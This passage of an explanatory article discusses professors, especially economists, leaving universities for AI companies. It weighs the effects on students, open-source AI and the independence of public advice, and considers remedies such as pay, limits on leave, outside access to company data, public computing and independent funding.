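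Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's college of computing, argues that professors' departures will make it harder for Western countries to compete in open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt), where their main rivals are Chinese. Most of the labs that hire professors keep their best models closed. Before Sanmi Koyejo left Stanford for Meta, one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Students who come later may have nobody to supervise such a project.

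The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* makes a similar argument about software. Berkeley labs that could plan five years ahead produced Spark and Ray, free programs that spread heavy computing work over many machines. The foundation has a stake in the argument because it supports open-source projects. The report's clearest evidence is Gofman and Jin's count of departures, which shows that professors left but doesn't show what happened to the software.

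AI safety research has also shifted away from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how companies and non-profits, which have more resources and can move faster, now do much of it. A university may still be the better place for a project that would take ten years or that every company in the industry would dislike.

For economists, the nearest equivalent to software like Spark is a public measure or dataset that other people can build on. Stanford's payroll study is one example, and its researchers didn't need an AI lab's permission to publish it.

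### Who is left to advise the public

Molly Kinder said the number of trusted experts on AI and work is limited. She told Tiku that public debate would suffer if the new recruits couldn't speak freely. If they can, the public may learn more from them than before, because they have better data.

Working for a company can make an expert's advice harder to trust, even if his views stay the same. If a Senate committee asked Korinek whether AI companies should pay a special tax to support people who lose their jobs, he could give the same answer he would have given as a full-time professor, but senators would still have to consider whether Anthropic had influenced it. They would probably want to hear from a second economist who knew the subject equally well, and few economists do.

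Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, and Frazier take the argument further in their September essay on why they chose not to join the labs. They note that the labs' staff use models months ahead of anything the public can buy, and write that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. They argue that people with such tools will be more productive and more powerful, and that expertise is collecting in a few companies, which they call the "Silicon Tower". They fear that society will be left with too few people who understand AI well enough to govern it.

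Chandar and Frazier's argument also applies to them. If the most useful knowledge exists only inside the labs, they won't have it either, because they are staying outside. An outsider can study what AI has done to payrolls, but may learn about a new model's abilities months too late to warn anyone. Chandar and Frazier do keep the freedom to publish and the trust that comes with it. A government that wants both kinds of knowledge needs some experts who have worked in the labs and some who haven't.

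### How much of this is really lost?

The four economists are on leave, so their universities may get them back with knowledge they couldn't have gained on campus. Kristin Harlan, who runs communications for the dean of Stanford's business school, objected to calling the departures harmful and said that ties with industry complement the school's mission, according to The News International. The dean, Sarah Soule, said she was worried. Both views can be right if the professors return, but the records of AI researchers suggest that most people who leave for industry stay there for years.

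Experts hired by companies can also share their knowledge with the public without returning to a university. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, a non-profit, and Pamela Mishkin has explained to reporters what can't be learned from usage data.

The companies also provide some data in return, such as the figures on Claude that the payroll study used. But Anthropic chose what data to release and can stop releasing it at any time.

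Another reply, that every professor who leaves makes room for someone else, works badly for professors on leave, because they still hold their posts. A university that stops paying an average full professor of economics saves about $263,000 a year, enough for one and a half assistant professors on average pay. But it may need that money again in two years, so it can't safely promise anyone a permanent job and is more likely to hire a visiting professor.

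The number of posts that would open up is also tiny. American universities award roughly 1,300 doctorates in economics a year. If all four economists resigned and their universities replaced each with a new graduate, there would be one extra post for every 325 graduates.

New economists could have used the posts that departing professors left. Ben Casselman reported in the New York Times in July 2025 that the long boom in jobs for people with economics doctorates had ended. The federal government, one of the main employers outside universities, had frozen hiring that January, and in May the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its workforce by about 10%. Harvard paused faculty and staff hiring in March, and a professor's departure doesn't open a job for a young economist if the university has stopped filling vacancies. The results of the 2026 hiring round weren't in by early December 2025,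 since economics departments make most of their offers in the new year.

Universities create posts when they want to. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Have Gone on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, reports exploding demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, while the market for other humanities scholars may be bleaker than ever. Economics departments could respond to AI in the same way, and a weak job market should make good candidates easier to find, but it also makes jobs at OpenAI more attractive to them.

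### Paying professors more

Universities could try to keep professors by raising their pay, but matching what companies pay top researchers would be very expensive. Akcigit and colleagues found that the pay threshold for the top 1% of AI researchers is about $1.5 million a year higher in industry than in universities. The money needed to close that gap for one person could instead hire nine assistant professors of economics at average pay.

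Keeping young economists would cost less. The bottom of OpenAI's advertised range is about $100,000 above the average salary of an assistant professor, or a little under $50,000 above it if the professor already earns full pay over the summer. To match it, a department with ten assistant professors would need between half a million and a million dollars more each year, excluding shares. Some rich universities could afford that, but professors in other fields, such as history and physics, would ask why economists deserved the extra pay.

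In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that universities should limit pay rises for famous professors rather than compete with companies for them. They would spend the money on doctoral students and temporary researchers. They also want tenure committees to reward people who advise governments, maintain free software or explain their work to the public. They reason that great science comes more from large teams and good institutions than from lone geniuses.

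They suggest that universities compete by offering freedom, since some researchers accept lower pay so they can publish. That may keep a professor whose outside offer is slightly better, but it won't do much against an offer of three times the university salary, and companies can weaken this advantage by letting economists publish. But higher pay for doctoral students would help with the problem Saphra faces and reach far more people than a raise for one star professor.

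### Leave and joint posts

Limits on leave are attractive mainly because they cost a university almost nothing. Under a rule like Stanford's, which allows two years of leave in every seven, a department can plan for absences and students know when a supervisor should be back.

A stricter limit on leave could lead more professors to resign. An economist whose shares vest evenly over four years gives up half of them by returning after two years but three-quarters by returning after one, and may resign instead. Other professors would decide not to go at all, so the net effect is hard to guess. Universities have different rules, so researchers could find out cheaply by comparing how many professors leave and return under each.

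A joint post lets a professor keep teaching part-time, which many top labs once allowed, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). This should help students more than a complete absence does, but there is little evidence. Of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's study, 70 kept their university jobs, but the main estimates don't separate them from the 141 who left completely. Joint posts don't protect independence, because a part-time economist at Anthropic has the same employer and perhaps the same kind of shares as a full-time one.

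Instead of shortening professors' leave, a university could attach conditions to it. For example, it could require them to keep meeting their existing doctoral students and to tell the university whether the company can block their papers. Neither condition would be much of a burden, and a company that wants a particular professor badly enough would probably accept a few hours of supervision a month.

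### Letting outsiders use the data

For economists, access to the companies' data would probably help more than any other remedy. It would weaken one of the main reasons to leave universities, and it would let the economists who stay check the work of those who left.

As first steps, Anthropic publishes summaries, and OpenAI has given an initial group of outside projects access to approved data. But OpenAI keeps the right to review the results before publication, which it could give up without losing anything except control. In the survey on conflicts of interest, this condition damaged readers' trust the most.

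A stronger version would have someone other than the company hold the data. The US Census Bureau already runs secure research centres where approved economists work with confidential records of employers and wages. In a similar arrangement for AI, a company might give the bureau records of how much each business customer uses its models and for what kinds of task. Census staff would match the customers to payroll records and remove the names. An economist would apply with a research plan, run the analysis inside the secure system, and take away only the results. Staff would first check whether the results reveal anything about an individual person or firm, but not whether they would embarrass the AI company.

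This would let outsiders study AI use and junior hiring firm by firm, which they can't do now. Running the system would probably cost millions of dollars a year. Persuading the companies and their customers to agree, or passing a law that makes them, would be harder than paying for it. The European Union has such a law for large online platforms, the Digital Services Act. Since October 2025, it has let approved researchers request internal data from the platforms, but only to study certain risks to society. Lawmakers wrote it mainly with social media and search engines in mind.

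### Public computing power

Computer scientists often leave because universities can't give them enough computing power. The National AI Research Resource, an American government project, would lend researchers computers, data and AI models they couldn't afford. In January 2023 a federal task force estimated it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot version a year later, with contributions from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

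The full version needs money from Congress. In *AI's Brain Drain*, Technically Optimistic expected a vote soon on the Create AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would have made the resource permanent. That Congress ended without passing the bill, and its supporters reintroduced it in March 2025.

Even the full resource would be small compared with what companies spend. The task force's figure comes to about $430 million a year. Schneier and Sanders put 2025 spending on building AI by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion, or about $430 million every ten hours. Public computers on that scale won't let a professor train a rival to Claude, but they could support experiments on smaller models and give doctoral students better computers to work with.

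Schneier and Sanders prefer a more modest goal, and praise Apertus, a language model built by two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre. Its makers have released the finished model, the training data and the details of how they trained it. They want a model that businesses and public offices can trust, and aren't trying to compete with the most capable systems.

Economists would gain less from this, because most can work on ordinary machines. The rising cost of commercial AI models is a bigger problem. Soule said that Stanford had signed an agreement with Anthropic over the summer to give students and professors access to Claude, but that research needed more than the agreement covered. Anthropic has hired one of her professors and also sells tools to the others. She said that most university leaders share the worry about budgets and that it has no easy answer.

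### Who pays for outside research

Good outside research on AI and the economy can be inexpensive. The Sloan Foundation (2020), a private charity, gave Gofman $50,000 to study what happens to students when AI professors leave. AI companies now offer grants of a similar size, and the OpenAI Foundation has far more to spend.

| Funding | Who pays | Amount | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to Michael Gofman | Sloan Foundation | $50,000 | No AI company involved |
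| Economic Futures Research Awards | Anthropic | $10,000–$50,000 a project | $5,000 of credit for using Claude, and advice on Anthropic's data |
| Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI | $25,000 a project, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant | Approved company data, and a review before publication |
| Econ Lab and related work | OpenAI Foundation | An initial $250 million in total | Grants, fellowships, commissioned research and jobs |

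Anthropic asks the people it funds to share their findings within six months. That suits someone who already has the data to answer one question quickly, but it rules out following graduates for three years to see who finds work. The programme's suggested topics include job losses, the effects on tax systems, and how to speed up "beneficial adoption" of AI, which would help Anthropic's sales. The company has closed applications. It also arranged events with Georgetown University and the London School of Economics in 2025, where researchers could present policy proposals to officials.

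The OpenAI Foundation's initial $250 million would pay for 5,000 studies the size of Gofman's. Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher the same amount over four years. One aim of the foundation's Econ Lab is to build a field of "AGI-serious economic thinkers", so economists who doubt that AI will transform the economy may find it harder to get a grant. The lab can also hire economists, which could draw more of them out of universities.

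The foundation is a non-profit, but it isn't independent of OpenAI. It held about a quarter of the company's shares after a restructuring in October 2025. If a study it paid for led to rules that made OpenAI less profitable, the foundation would have less to spend on its other work, including curing diseases. Its staff wouldn't necessarily reject such a study, but the funding creates the same kind of conflict of interest as an economist's shares.

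Stephen Casper is open to taking an AI lab's money through a third party, partly because federal science funding has become uncertain. Whether using a third party solves the problem depends on who picks the projects. The Health Effects Institute, an American research body set up in 1980, is an encouraging example. Carmakers and the government's environmental agency shared the cost of its research on air pollution, but neither chose the studies. In 2000 it published a reanalysis confirming that people in cities with dirtier air died sooner, a result carmakers would not have wanted.

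AI companies could set up something similar for research on jobs. Each would pay in according to its revenue, and a panel of economists with no stake in any of the companies would award the grants. A company could still stop paying if it disliked the results, unless it had committed the money several years in advance. None of the four programmes in the table works this way.

### Refusing to join

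Of the possible remedies, a personal pledge places the least burden on everyone except the person who makes it. Casper made his on social media in May 2026. Chandar and Frazier explained their decision publicly, but their essay's title indicates only that they have said no so far.

A pledge gives readers some information that a disclosure form can't, because it concerns future jobs and not past payments. But it can't be enforced, and someone who changes their mind in five years will face only minor social disapproval and will probably earn a very good salary.

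Pledges don't give economists data or computing power, and if only the most scrupulous economists make them, the companies will hire from the rest. If lawmakers prefer experts with ties to industry, as Casper heard, an economist who refuses to join gives up some influence as well as the money. Congressional committees could change this at no cost by inviting at least one witness without such ties to every hearing on AI and jobs.
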